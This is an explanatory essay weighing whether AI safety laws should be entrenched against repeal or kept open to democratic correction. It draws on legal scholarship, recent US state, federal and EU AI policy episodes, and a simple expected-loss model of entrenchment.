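# Entrenching AI Safety Rules versus Preserving Democratic Correctability

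## What it means to entrench a safety rule

Entrenchment means making a legal rule harder to repeal or amend than an ordinary law, which a simple majority of a legislature can change. Constitutions are the familiar example. As AI systems have grown more capable, some people who worry about catastrophe have argued for entrenching AI safety laws, because a later government might repeal them at a bad moment and nobody could undo an AI catastrophe. Opponents care more about democratic correctability, the ability of a later majority to notice that a rule is mistaken and change it without undue difficulty. Many also hold that past generations have no right to govern the living through rules the living cannot change, which lawyers call the dead-hand objection.

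### What an AI safety rule is

An AI safety rule is a legal duty on the companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. It is meant to prevent large-scale harm, such as a model helping someone build a weapon or a developer losing control of its model.

The laws now in force are fairly light. California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier AI statutes, which center on transparency, incident reports and safety frameworks, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it will test its models and what it will do about dangerous ones. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, points to an emerging consensus that developers should have to write and publish these documents.

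One stricter rule is a duty to test a model before release. Under the SAFE AI Act, which three members of the House of Representatives released as a discussion draft in early December 2026, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates it the strongest of three frontier AI bills now under discussion in Congress, partly because the Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

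A compute threshold imposes legal duties only on developers who use more than a set number of calculations to train a model. The number is a proxy for danger, and sometimes a poor one. In a review of state bills, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) raised the problem of smaller models that reach worrying capabilities through more efficient training.

Lawmakers can also ban a class of system outright. The SAFE AI Act comes close. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, limit how fast a company's models become more capable and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as the power to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems without people.

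All these rules bind companies, but that does not mean they bind future legislators. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), together with Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other groups, asked the leaders of the US Senate for safety standards that are "mandatory, binding, and enforceable," in contrast to AI companies' voluntary promises. Even if Congress adopted everything the coalition requested, the next Congress could repeal it. How strict a rule is does not determine how hard it is to remove, and even a trivial rule can be nearly permanent.

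### Making and repealing an ordinary law

In the United States, a bill becomes law when majorities in the House and the Senate agree on identical text and the president signs it. If the president vetoes the bill, two-thirds of each chamber can override the veto, though the Congressional Research Service notes that this rarely succeeds. Congress can repeal a law by passing a new bill through the same process, and where two statutes conflict, the later one prevails. State AI laws are also vulnerable because Congress can displace them. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would have set aside state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

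Repealing a federal statute often takes more than a simple majority. Senators can delay most bills indefinitely unless sixty of the hundred vote to end debate, and a president who supports the existing law can veto its repeal. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) cites an estimate that a policy change supported by three-quarters of Americans has only a 39 percent chance of becoming law. Inertia therefore gives every statute some protection, and entrenchment is any protection that lawmakers add beyond that.

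Suppose a chamber has 100 members, all voting. Under simple majority rule, repeal needs 51 votes, so 50 members can keep a law on the books. If the law includes a clause requiring a two-thirds vote for repeal, the number needed rises to 67, and the blocking minority, the smallest group that can keep the law in force, falls to 34. In a passage from *The Concept of Law* that appears in Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart wrote that a special procedure serves "not so much to bind successors, as to eliminate them" on the issue, because it hands their power over that issue to a new body with its own voting rule.

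Levinson and Sachs call a law entrenched only when something stops a present majority from getting its way. Laws against murder have lasted because nearly everyone still wants them, so their durability alone doesn't make them entrenched. An entrenched rule is harder to change, and Levinson and Sachs find two baselines for that comparison in the legal literature. One is a process that follows majority opinion, and the other is the effort it took to create the rule. A statute that passes 51 to 49 and needs 67 votes to repeal is entrenched by both measures. The US Constitution is entrenched by the first but perhaps not by the second, since adopting it also took far more than a bare majority.

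### The scale of rigidity

Legal rules range from those that one person can cancel in an afternoon to those that no lawful procedure can change. The steps below use American procedures, except the last, whose best-known examples are in other countries.

| Form of the rule | Who makes it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president alone | The same president or any later one, alone |
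| Ordinary statute | Majorities in both chambers and the president | The same |
| Statute with a supermajority repeal rule | Majorities in both chambers and the president | A larger majority, such as two-thirds, if the clause is valid |
| Constitutional provision | Normally two-thirds of both chambers and three-quarters of the states | The same |
| Eternity clause | The authors of a constitution | Nobody, short of replacing the constitution |

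Executive orders, the written directives that presidents issue to shape policy, are the least entrenched. They can carry the force of law when they rest on a power the president has, but a later president can generally revoke them, as Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*. Within weeks of taking office, Bill Clinton, George W. Bush and Barack Obama each reversed his predecessor's policy on what federal contractors must tell workers about union dues. Some current AI policy also depends on executive orders. Shortly before the Obernolte and Trahan draft came out, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, which he or a later president could revoke.

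The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would sit one step up, as ordinary statutes.

Most constitutional scholars think the next step, a statute with its own supermajority repeal clause, would not work in the United States. In the leading case, *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879), the Supreme Court let Ohio's legislature move a county seat that an earlier legislature had "permanently established" elsewhere. The Court reasoned that each legislature stands with its predecessors on "a footing of perfect equality" and has the same power to repeal that they had to enact. On that view, Congress could ignore a two-thirds clause and repeal the law by the usual majorities. Levinson and Sachs report this as the consensus, but add that the rule against such clauses has had little testing because legislatures have seldom tried them. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule see no sound basis for the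 rule. American advocates of an AI statute with a supermajority repeal clause would therefore have to win a constitutional argument before the clause had any effect.

Constitutional provisions avoid that problem, since everyone accepts that a constitution outranks a statute, but they are hard to adopt. An eternity clause goes further, because the constitution itself declares it unamendable. Germany's constitution has the best-known example. The U.S. Constitution has a similar provision, under which an ordinary amendment cannot deprive a state of equal representation in the Senate without that state's consent.

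### Binding from outside the legislature

Three other devices do not fit on this ladder because they place the obstacle somewhere other than in a legislature's own voting rules.

A treaty is a commitment to other countries. Congress can repeal the domestic law that carries out a treaty, but until the United States lawfully withdraws, its partners can accuse it of breach. In a company, trustees can hold shares, or the right to choose directors, for a stated purpose. Some AI companies have given such trustees a say over who runs them, and an election does not alter a trust's terms. An independent regulator moves decisions from elected politicians to officials whom the current government cannot easily dismiss. The usual model is the central bank, which governments insulate so that politicians cannot loosen monetary policy before an election.

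These devices can be combined. In the Basel Accords, a group of central banks, including the US Federal Reserve, agreed on minimum capital requirements for banks. Levinson and Sachs describe the result as doubly entrenched, at least from the perspective of American politics, because an insulated body set the rule and departing from it would mean breaking an international agreement. They add that delegation protects a policy only to the extent that the delegation itself is hard to reverse. An agency created by an ordinary statute can lose its powers through another.

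### Formal and functional entrenchment

The main argument of Levinson and Sachs's article is that legal barriers are only part of what keeps laws in place. Formal entrenchment works through the legal rules that govern change, such as voting thresholds, amendment procedures and bans on repeal. Functional entrenchment instead alters political conditions, so that repeal stays lawful but becomes unlikely.

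Their usual example is Social Security, the American public pension program. Congress could abolish it tomorrow through the ordinary legislative process. But the program turned older Americans, who had not been an active or especially powerful constituency, into an organized group with benefits to defend. Franklin Roosevelt had intended something like this, and boasted that "no damn politician" could ever scrap the program. Posner and Vermeule give a smaller example. A legislature that wants to keep bicycles out of a park, but cannot pass an unrepealable ban, can tear up the concrete paths and lay gravel.

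An AI safety law could acquire the same kind of protection. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December 2026 the White House gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. If a statute made such audits a lasting requirement, the auditing firms would have a business to protect and would probably lobby against repeal, whether or not the audits caught anything.

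This section covers formal entrenchment, in a slightly broader sense than Levinson and Sachs use. They classify delegation to agencies and international bodies as functional entrenchment because the legislature keeps its legal power to act. But notice periods for leaving a treaty and clauses that protect a regulator from dismissal are written legal obstacles, so they count as formal here. Written obstacles are the ones that drafters can choose deliberately and later drafters can find and remove.

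If courts refuse to enforce formal entrenchment, politicians will look for functional entrenchment instead, and Levinson and Sachs worry that this distorts policy. Someone who wants a climate law to survive may prefer tradable emissions permits to a carbon tax, even if the tax is the better policy, because permits create investors who will defend the law. An AI law designed to attract defenders could be worse policy for the same reason.

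Formal locks need political support. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks why a popular president or a determined majority would obey a constitutional limit that stands in the way. Courts do not settle the question, because people must still decide to obey them. James Madison, one of the designers of the US Constitution, feared that written rights would prove to be "parchment barriers" and hoped to protect them by giving power to people whose interests would lead them to uphold the rules. A clause requiring a two-thirds vote to repeal an AI law has the same weakness, since it holds only as long as a smaller majority that wants repeal accepts that it lacks the votes.

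### The two errors

A legislature can make a safety rule too easy or too hard to repeal. If repeal is too easy, a later majority can throw out a good rule. Suppose Congress requires testing before release. After five years without a disaster, companies complain about the delay, and a new majority drops the requirement a few months before the arrival of a model that the tests would have caught. A valid clause requiring a two-thirds vote for repeal would have saved the requirement. If repeal is too hard, a bad rule stays. Suppose Congress instead passes a compute threshold with such a clause, and developers then learn to get dangerous capabilities out of much less compute. Sixty senators want to replace the threshold, but it stays in place because the other 40, some of them from states whose companies profit from the gap in the rule, refuse.

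Levinson and Sachs weigh two risks, locking in mistaken policies and mistakenly reversing good ones, and decline to say that either is worse in general. They note that stability has some value of its own, since people can plan around a rule they expect to last. The balance is unusually hard to judge for AI. AEI's report describes frontier AI as changing faster than detailed rules can follow, so the more technical a rule is, the more likely entrenchment is to lock in a mistake. Hashim and colleagues complain that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, a very long wait at the current pace of AI development, but an outdated rule would also do a good deal of harm in that time.

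Being unable to change a safety rule can lead to irreversible harm, meaning a loss that no later decision can repair, just as repealing one can. The senators who cannot replace the outdated threshold may face the same catastrophe as the ones who dropped the tests. Whether to entrench a given safety rule therefore depends on how likely each error is for that rule, how much of the damage could be repaired, and whether the repeal terms can be written to reduce one error without adding as much to the other.

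## How often laws without special protection are undone

The argument for entrenching AI safety rules depends on a prediction that ordinary rules will not survive long enough to matter. Since January 2025, President Trump has revoked his predecessor's AI order, Colorado has replaced its AI law before it took effect, and the European Union has postponed large parts of its AI Act. But research on laws in other fields suggests that most last far longer.

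### The 2023 executive order

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers to test their models and report to the government. Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, without needing approval from Congress or a court. According to CIO Dive, a technology news site, Trump called the duty to hand over safety tests overly burdensome and bad for innovation.

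Biden's administration acted by executive order because Congress was gridlocked. In *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, MacCleery (2026), who has long campaigned for safety regulation, describes the resulting policy as "written in sand" and says it used up time and political capital that could have gone into a statute.

Part of the policy outlived the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation still tests models before release, as the government began doing under Biden, through voluntary agreements with the major developers, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. The White House later changed its mind about the risk, which CIO Dive attributes to the debut of Mythos, a powerful model from Anthropic. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary testing in the 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some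 people involved wanted the testing to be mandatory, but the final text rules out any reading that would authorize compulsory licensing or preclearance, as Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports. The White House finalized the testing framework in August but had still not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) came out in September. With its December request that developers hire outside auditors, the administration has moved some way back toward the purpose of Biden's order, though developers still have no general federal duty to submit their models for testing.

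### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 act was the first broad US state AI law. It dealt with discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as those about jobs, housing and health care, so it was more a consumer protection law than a defense against catastrophe. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations," according to the privacy advocacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), and then spent two years urging legislators to revise it. In 2025 they failed to agree on amendments and instead moved the start date from February to June 30, 2026.

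By the spring of 2026, a federal lawsuit was challenging the law, and Attorney General Phil Weiser had said he would not enforce the original version that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. MacCleery wrote in March that more than 150 industry lobbyists had apparently worked to weaken the law. Senators introduced the replacement bill on May 1 and Polis signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official record, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

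Colorado rewrote its 2024 AI act in 2026, before it took effect. The rewrite dropped several broad obligations, including the duty of developers and users of covered systems to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination (Ropes & Gray, 2026). It also dropped mandatory bias audits and impact assessments, in which a company studies the likely harms of its system. The remaining requirements mainly concern transparency. Companies must tell people when they use a covered system and explain its role within 30 days of an adverse decision. People can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider. These requirements begin on January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a pending lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay them.

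A two-thirds requirement for repeal would probably not have saved the original law. The Senate passed the rewrite 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, far above any ordinary supermajority. Polis signed both laws and Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both, so the change did not come from a hostile new majority. However, the final votes overstate how much legislators agreed, because those who preferred the original were choosing between a weaker law and one that the attorney general would not enforce. With enough votes to block the rewrite, they might have bargained for more.

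### The EU's digital omnibus

The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, entered into force in August 2024, with duties that begin in stages. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a set of amendments called the digital omnibus on AI. The European Parliament adopted its final position on June 16, 2026, and the Council, where national governments vote, followed on June 29. The changes took effect on July 27, a little over eight months after the proposal and six days before some of the most demanding duties were due to start.

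The largest change delayed the duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Many systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2028. Lawmakers also softened the rule on AI literacy. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they must take measures to support that understanding.

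The revision also strengthened parts of the act. It banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, effective December 2, 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it also gave the AI Office, the Commission's specialist AI body, a larger enforcement role. The National Law Review (2026) cautions companies against treating the omnibus as a general pause. If the original act had been hard to amend, the new bans would have been hard to add too.

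Passing or amending most EU laws takes more than a bare majority in the Council. At least 55 percent of member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, must vote in favor. The AI Act met this threshold in 2024, and its revision met it two years later. This is symmetric entrenchment, in which a rule is as hard to change as it was to pass. It did not prevent the delay, because the governments themselves wanted more time.

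### How long laws usually last

These three cases are well known because something happened to them, so they can't show how often such laws are repealed. The frontier AI statutes in California, New York and Illinois are still on the books, though all are young. State laws also survived a serious attempt in Congress to disable them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Supporters in the Senate cut the ban to five years and added exceptions, but the Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill, according to *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* by LawAI, a legal think tank.

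The best evidence on laws in general comes from the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, who studied more than 800 state policies that American voters had narrowly passed or rejected since 1900. All the votes fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage. A measure that gets 50.5 percent has nearly the same support as one that gets 49.5 percent, and small accidents of turnout or weather may decide which becomes law. If the narrowly passed and narrowly rejected measures look very different decades later, passage itself is the likely cause. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

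After 100 years, just under 80 percent of the narrowly passed policies were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of the narrowly rejected ones. Most of the rejected policies that eventually became law did so in the first few decades, and the gap closed very slowly after that. Larger policies lasted about as long as smaller ones, and the results were similar across topics. Smaller samples of ordinary legislation and of referendums abroad showed a similar pattern, although in Congress a failed proposal often passed later in a weaker form.

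Freitas-Groff argues that policies last because people stop paying attention to them. A policy is prominent around the time of the vote, then interest moves elsewhere and nobody bothers to remove it. The data showed little evidence that policies last because they create their own supporters, as Social Security did. Policies likely to attract more attention after the vote lasted somewhat less well. AI safety rules probably belong in that group, since AI has become steadily more important to voters, companies and presidents. A rule passed now is therefore unlikely to survive by being forgotten.

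There are two other reasons not to apply the 80 percent figure directly to AI statutes. Some of these policies had more protection than an ordinary law, because ballot measures can amend a state's constitution and because California's legislature generally needs voters' approval to change a statute that voters initiated. Freitas-Groff also counted a policy as surviving if some version of it was still in place, so Colorado's AI law might count as surviving.

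Congress amends laws more often than it repeals them. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, followed major acts of Congress to see which ones later Congresses amended. Laws shaped by divided government or a wide ideological gap between the House and Senate were less durable than those passed by strong, unified coalitions. A federal AI statute will probably need votes from both parties to get past the Senate's sixty-vote rule, so a broad compromise may be the only kind of law available, and Congress may soon reopen it. Because the study counts amendments that strengthened laws as well as those that weakened them, it cannot show how often Congress removed the part of a law that mattered most.

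Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) studied the narrower question of how federal domestic programs end. They tracked programs created from the early 1970s to the early 2000s and found that survival depended heavily on who held Congress. A program was more likely to end when the partisan makeup of the current Congress differed from that of the Congress that created it. Their work counts against the common belief that government programs almost never end. It also gives some support to advocates of entrenchment, who worry about this kind of turnover.

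### Executive rules and statutes

Presidents have revoked only about a quarter of executive orders, and many of those had been out of use for years. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 at once, which the White House described as obsolete or inactive. The low overall rate does not show that a contested order is safe from revocation.

*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower 2017) finds that party is a major factor in whether executive orders last. Revocation becomes more likely when the White House changes parties, especially for orders whose effects depend on continued enforcement. Reagan barred foreign aid to organizations that provide abortions, and every president who has since taken over from the other party has reversed the policy. Orders that move government property, money or staff are about 9 percentage points less likely to be revoked, partly because revocation cannot undo transfers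 already made.

Biden's executive order on AI included a reporting duty that depended on the president's continued support, and it ended the day a president who opposed it took office. The order's testing policy had more lasting effects. The government's testing staff had already built expertise and working relationships with the companies, and these were still useful to an administration that had rejected the order.

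Executive orders and statutes differ most in durability for the rules safety advocates care about most, which are contested and need continuous enforcement. If Congress had enacted the 2023 reporting duty, Trump could not have canceled it alone. An ordinary statute would give a rule that now rests on an executive order much of the protection people expect from entrenchment, without the constitutional dispute over supermajority clauses.

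### Weakening a law without repealing it

A statute can remain in force but do much less than legislators intended if the executive does not enforce it. In April 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States, and the Supreme Court upheld the law the following January. Days later Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he extended the order several times. In Colorado, legislators had left enforcement to the attorney general, so his announcement was enough to suspend the 2024 act before the rewrite replaced it.

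People who never vote on a law can still delay it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two reasons for the omnibus: technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, and national governments had been slow to set up supervisory bodies. These missed deadlines made the AI Act's original timetable impractical and postponement reasonable, without anyone having to oppose the Act openly.

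Congress can also weaken a law by withholding money. Most American agencies depend on funds that Congress approves each year, so a majority can shrink a testing body by declining to fund it. A clause requiring two-thirds of Congress to repeal the body's powers would not guarantee its budget. Funding can also lapse if legislators do nothing, whereas repeal requires them to pass a bill.

Laws also lose force as the world changes. Political scientists call this policy drift, which Galvin and Hacker define as a change in a policy's results that occurs because nobody updates its rules. They trace its political effects in fields including labor law, health care and welfare. A minimum wage fixed in dollars buys less each year as prices rise, even if every employer obeys it. A compute threshold can drift in the same way.

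Entrenchment can make drift worse, because a clause that blocks repeal usually blocks updates too. Opponents who lack the votes for repeal also have more reason to seek a smaller budget or a friendly enforcer. To prevent this, a drafter would have to protect funding, deadlines and enforcement as well as the text, perhaps by letting private parties sue when officials refuse to act, but each protection would take another decision away from later majorities.

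## The irreversibility argument for binding future majorities

Even if most ordinary statutes last, advocates of entrenchment fear that one lapse in a safety rule could lead to a harm that no later government could repair. Their argument has seven steps.

1. Some AI outcomes are irreversible. Human extinction is one. A permanent loss of self-government, whether to AI systems or to people who use them, is another.
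2. A majority that has died or lost control of its government cannot correct anything.
3. A rule that prevents such outcomes therefore protects democratic correctability as well as lives.
4. Legislators should adopt the rule before they have proof of the danger, because proof may come too late.
5. A later majority may repeal the rule while people still need it, and entrenchment would make that less likely.
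6. The harm that entrenchment prevents in this way is greater than the harm it does by keeping mistaken rules in force.
7. Legislators should therefore entrench the rule.

Steps 1 to 4 support having the rule, but an opponent of entrenchment can accept them all and still want an ordinary statute. Entrenching the rule also requires steps 5 and 6, which are predictions about how later legislators will behave and how much harm their mistakes will do. The argument is based on what later majorities themselves stand to lose, so it does not depend on precommitment, in which people bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses did at the mast.

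### Where trial and error fails

Democratic correction is a kind of trial and error. A legislature passes a law, sees how it works and revises it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), points out that people learned to manage wars, droughts and epidemics this way, because such disasters happened many times and humanity survived them all. For the species as a whole, he writes, even the worst were "mere ripples." Nobody could learn from a catastrophe that ended the species.

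Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. He includes extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers, and a world permanently stuck under a terrible regime. Because these risks allow "no second chances," he argues, people have to rely on foresight and build institutions that prevent such a catastrophe across the whole future. The stuck world matters most for the argument about democracy, because its people are alive and may badly want change but have no means of getting it. Even someone who cares only about correctability therefore has a reason to want a rule that prevents it.

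Ord's book opens with a case in which one extra veto may have prevented a nuclear war. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American warship dropped warning charges near the Soviet submarine B-59. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer gave his consent, which would have been enough on any of the other three submarines in the group. But B-59 happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, whose consent Savitsky also needed, and Arkhipov refused.

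On B-59, one man was enough to block the decision to fire. The high threshold applied to the irreversible act, and holding fire left every other choice open. Repealing a safety rule is a less clear case, because a legislature that regrets a repeal can pass the rule again, but it cannot undo a catastrophe that happens in the meantime. The argument is therefore strongest for rules whose absence could do great damage before a legislature could act.

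Ord's goal is "existential security," a condition in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low, and he thinks it will take lasting safeguards. *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his arithmetic. If the risk fell to 1 percent per century and stayed there, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If it started at 1 percent and then fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering such a catastrophe would be better than 90 percent.

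Both sides of the entrenchment debate can use this example. Advocates can say that protection must last for a very long time, which no ordinary statute guarantees. Opponents can reply that protection must also keep improving. A rule that held the risk at 1 percent forever would almost certainly fail eventually, and a clause that blocked amendment as well as repeal could keep the risk at that level.

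### The value of keeping options open

Two articles gave economists a more exact account of why irreversible choices deserve extra caution. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) deals with the development of natural areas, and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) uses the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Henry proved that a planner who replaces uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if the planner does not dislike risk, because the averages leave out the chance to learn something before deciding.

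Suppose a legislature must decide whether to allow a new kind of AI system. The system has a 90 percent chance of being safe, in which case it brings benefits worth 10 in each of two periods, and a 10 percent chance of causing an irreparable loss of 100. Allowing it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8. Never allowing it has a value of 0, so a planner who compared expected values would allow it.

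Now suppose that tests during the first period would show whether the system is safe. If the legislature waits, it gives up the first period's benefits but avoids the loss, so waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting is the better choice, even though the system is probably safe and waiting probably means forgoing some benefits.

Economists call the value of being able to use such information quasi-option value. In the example it is 9, because waiting without the tests would be worth nothing. Allowing an untested system in the second period has an expected value of −1, so the legislature would keep it out. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) compares this measure with the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed for business investment. Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the gain over making a final decision today, which here is 9 − 8, or 1.

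The general result holds for all-or-nothing choices like the one above, but it can fail for choices of degree, such as how strict a legislature should make a testing rule. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognized, though it still fails when people are very reluctant to accept less now in return for more later.

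Waiting also has to produce knowledge. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, states that delay gains nothing if further information cannot resolve the ignorance. Delay also gains nothing if a legislature learns something but can't act on it. Suppose a supermajority clause would, half the time, stop the legislature from lifting its ban on a system that had passed the tests. Waiting would then be worth 4.5, less than the 8 from allowing the system at once. For waiting to be worthwhile, legislators would have to lift the ban on a safe system at least eight times out of nine. Option value is therefore a good reason to have a safety rule, but a poor reason to make it hard to remove unless it has a release condition, a stated test that lifts or loosens the rule.

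The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied this reasoning to law. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposed that regulators who do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. He proposed a separate principle for catastrophes, where he thinks special precautions against the worst case make sense. *Irreversibility* (2010) explains that the word can mean a loss of flexibility, as in the economists' models, or the loss of something distinctive or unique, such as a species.

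The two meanings lead to different views of entrenchment. If a safety rule is meant to preserve flexibility, entrenching it defeats the purpose, because later majorities must be free to use what they learn. If it is meant to ensure that a certain loss never happens, entrenchment makes more sense, because no foreseeable discovery would make human extinction acceptable. But few actual rules simply forbid extinction. They try to prevent it by requiring tests, setting thresholds or banning a type of system, and new evidence can easily show that a particular measure does not work.

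### What the argument still needs

There is no reason to entrench a safety rule if later majorities can be trusted to keep it for as long as people need it. The irreversibility argument's missing premise is therefore that later majorities' wrongful repeals of good rules will do more harm in total than the bad rules that entrenchment would preserve.

Advocates of entrenchment can argue that legislators might repeal a safety rule because years without a disaster have led to complacency and company complaints, or because competition with another country makes the rule look like too great a handicap. But later legislators will know more about the technology than the people who wrote the rule, so a repeal might instead be the first sensible response to new evidence. Critics suspect that advocates too readily assume it would be shortsighted.

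### A test for entrenchment

A simple model of the trade-off between these considerations compares the same rule as an ordinary statute and as an entrenched one over a fixed period.

- p is the chance that the rule is right, meaning that it is worth keeping for the whole period.
- a is the chance that a future majority repeals a right rule, and b is the chance that it repeals a mistaken one.
- a′ and b′ are the same two chances if the rule is entrenched.
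- C is the loss from repealing a right rule.
- D is the loss from keeping a mistaken one.

With an ordinary statute, the expected loss is paC + (1 − p)(1 − b)D. The first term covers good rules that legislators repeal and the second covers bad rules that they fail to repeal. Under entrenchment the expected loss is pa′C + (1 − p)(1 − b′)D. Entrenchment pays when its expected loss is smaller, which simplifies to:

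p(a − a′)C > (1 − p)(b − b′)D

The left side is what entrenchment saves by protecting good rules, and the right side is what it costs by protecting bad ones.

Suppose that a future majority would repeal a right rule 30 percent of the time (a = 0.3) and a mistaken one 60 percent of the time (b = 0.6), and that entrenchment cuts these chances to 5 percent (a′ = 0.05) and 20 percent (b′ = 0.2). If the legislature is fairly confident in the rule, with p at 0.7, the left side is 0.175C and the right side is 0.12D. Entrenchment is then justified if C exceeds about 0.69D, so it can be worthwhile even if wrongly repealing the rule does somewhat less harm than wrongly keeping it. If the legislature is much less confident, with p at 0.2, the two sides are 0.05C and 0.32D, and C must exceed 6.4D.

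| Chance that the rule is right (p) | Entrenchment pays if C is more than |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.18D |
| 0.7 | 0.69D |
| 0.5 | 1.6D |
| 0.2 | 6.4D |

The model and its inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI rules, and records of past repeals would not be enough to estimate them. At p = 0.7, the inputs above imply that legislators repeal 39 percent of ordinary rules of this kind, but legislators who showed no judgment and repealed good and bad rules equally often could produce the same figure. To separate a from b, a researcher would have to decide which repeals were mistakes, and the two sides usually disagree about that.

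The model also treats repeal as a single event, so it leaves out budget cuts and other ways of weakening a law without repealing it. It does not account for legislatures that would pass an ordinary rule but reject an entrenched one.

Even so, some conclusions do not depend on the exact numbers. If later majorities are good at telling right rules from mistaken ones, b is much larger than a, and entrenchment mostly prevents useful repeals. If they are no better than chance, with a equal to b and a′ equal to b′, the repeal probabilities cancel out and the test becomes pC > (1 − p)D. A rule that people need for only a few years also benefits less from entrenchment, because a 3.5 percent chance of wrongful repeal each year adds up to about 30 percent over ten years and 51 percent over twenty.

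The estimate of p deserves suspicion because it comes from the people who want to entrench the rule. Legislators who entrench a mistaken rule are presumably just as sure of it as legislators who entrench a good one.

C is also easy to exaggerate, because repealing a safety rule may not lead to a catastrophe. If disaster has a 1 percent chance of striking before someone restores the rule, and would be 100 times as bad as keeping a mistaken rule, then C is about equal to D. Entrenchment then passes the test at p = 0.7 but fails it at p = 0.5.

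Some advocates would answer that extinction is so much worse than any regulatory mistake that the details hardly matter. If C were 1,000 times D, the legislature would need only about one chance in 600 of being right. But the same reasoning would support opposite rules. One legislator could use it to entrench a rule confining the most capable models to a few closely watched companies, and another to entrench the opposite rule, on the ground that concentrating such power risks a permanent dictatorship. Each rule has at least a small chance of preventing an irreversible loss. The reasoning supports both because it assumes that a mistaken safety rule can do only ordinary, repairable harm.

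### Irreversible losses on both sides

Sunstein made a similar complaint about the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against possible harms without waiting for proof. The principle has weaker and stronger versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration, as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, states that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists produced in 1998, goes further, calling for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens harm to health or the environment.

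Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, finds mild versions of the precautionary principle sensible, since regulators rarely have decisive evidence, but objects to strong versions. Regulation creates risks too, so a principle that forbids any risky course forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. People overlook this because they consider only some of the risks.

Entrenchment has the same problem, because a legislator who focuses on the repeal of a good rule will conclude that caution requires entrenching it, while one who focuses on being stuck with a bad rule will conclude that caution forbids entrenchment. The Rio wording does not settle the matter, because it covers when to start protecting people but not how hard a protection should be to remove.

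Some losses from a mistaken rule are permanent. For example, patients might die because the rule delayed an AI system's discovery of a treatment by two years. But Sunstein notes in a later article that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time does not run backward, so irreversibility alone cannot settle the question. Deaths from delay are final for the patients and their families, though humanity as a whole can recover from them. In the model, these deaths make D larger, perhaps much larger, without making it comparable to extinction.

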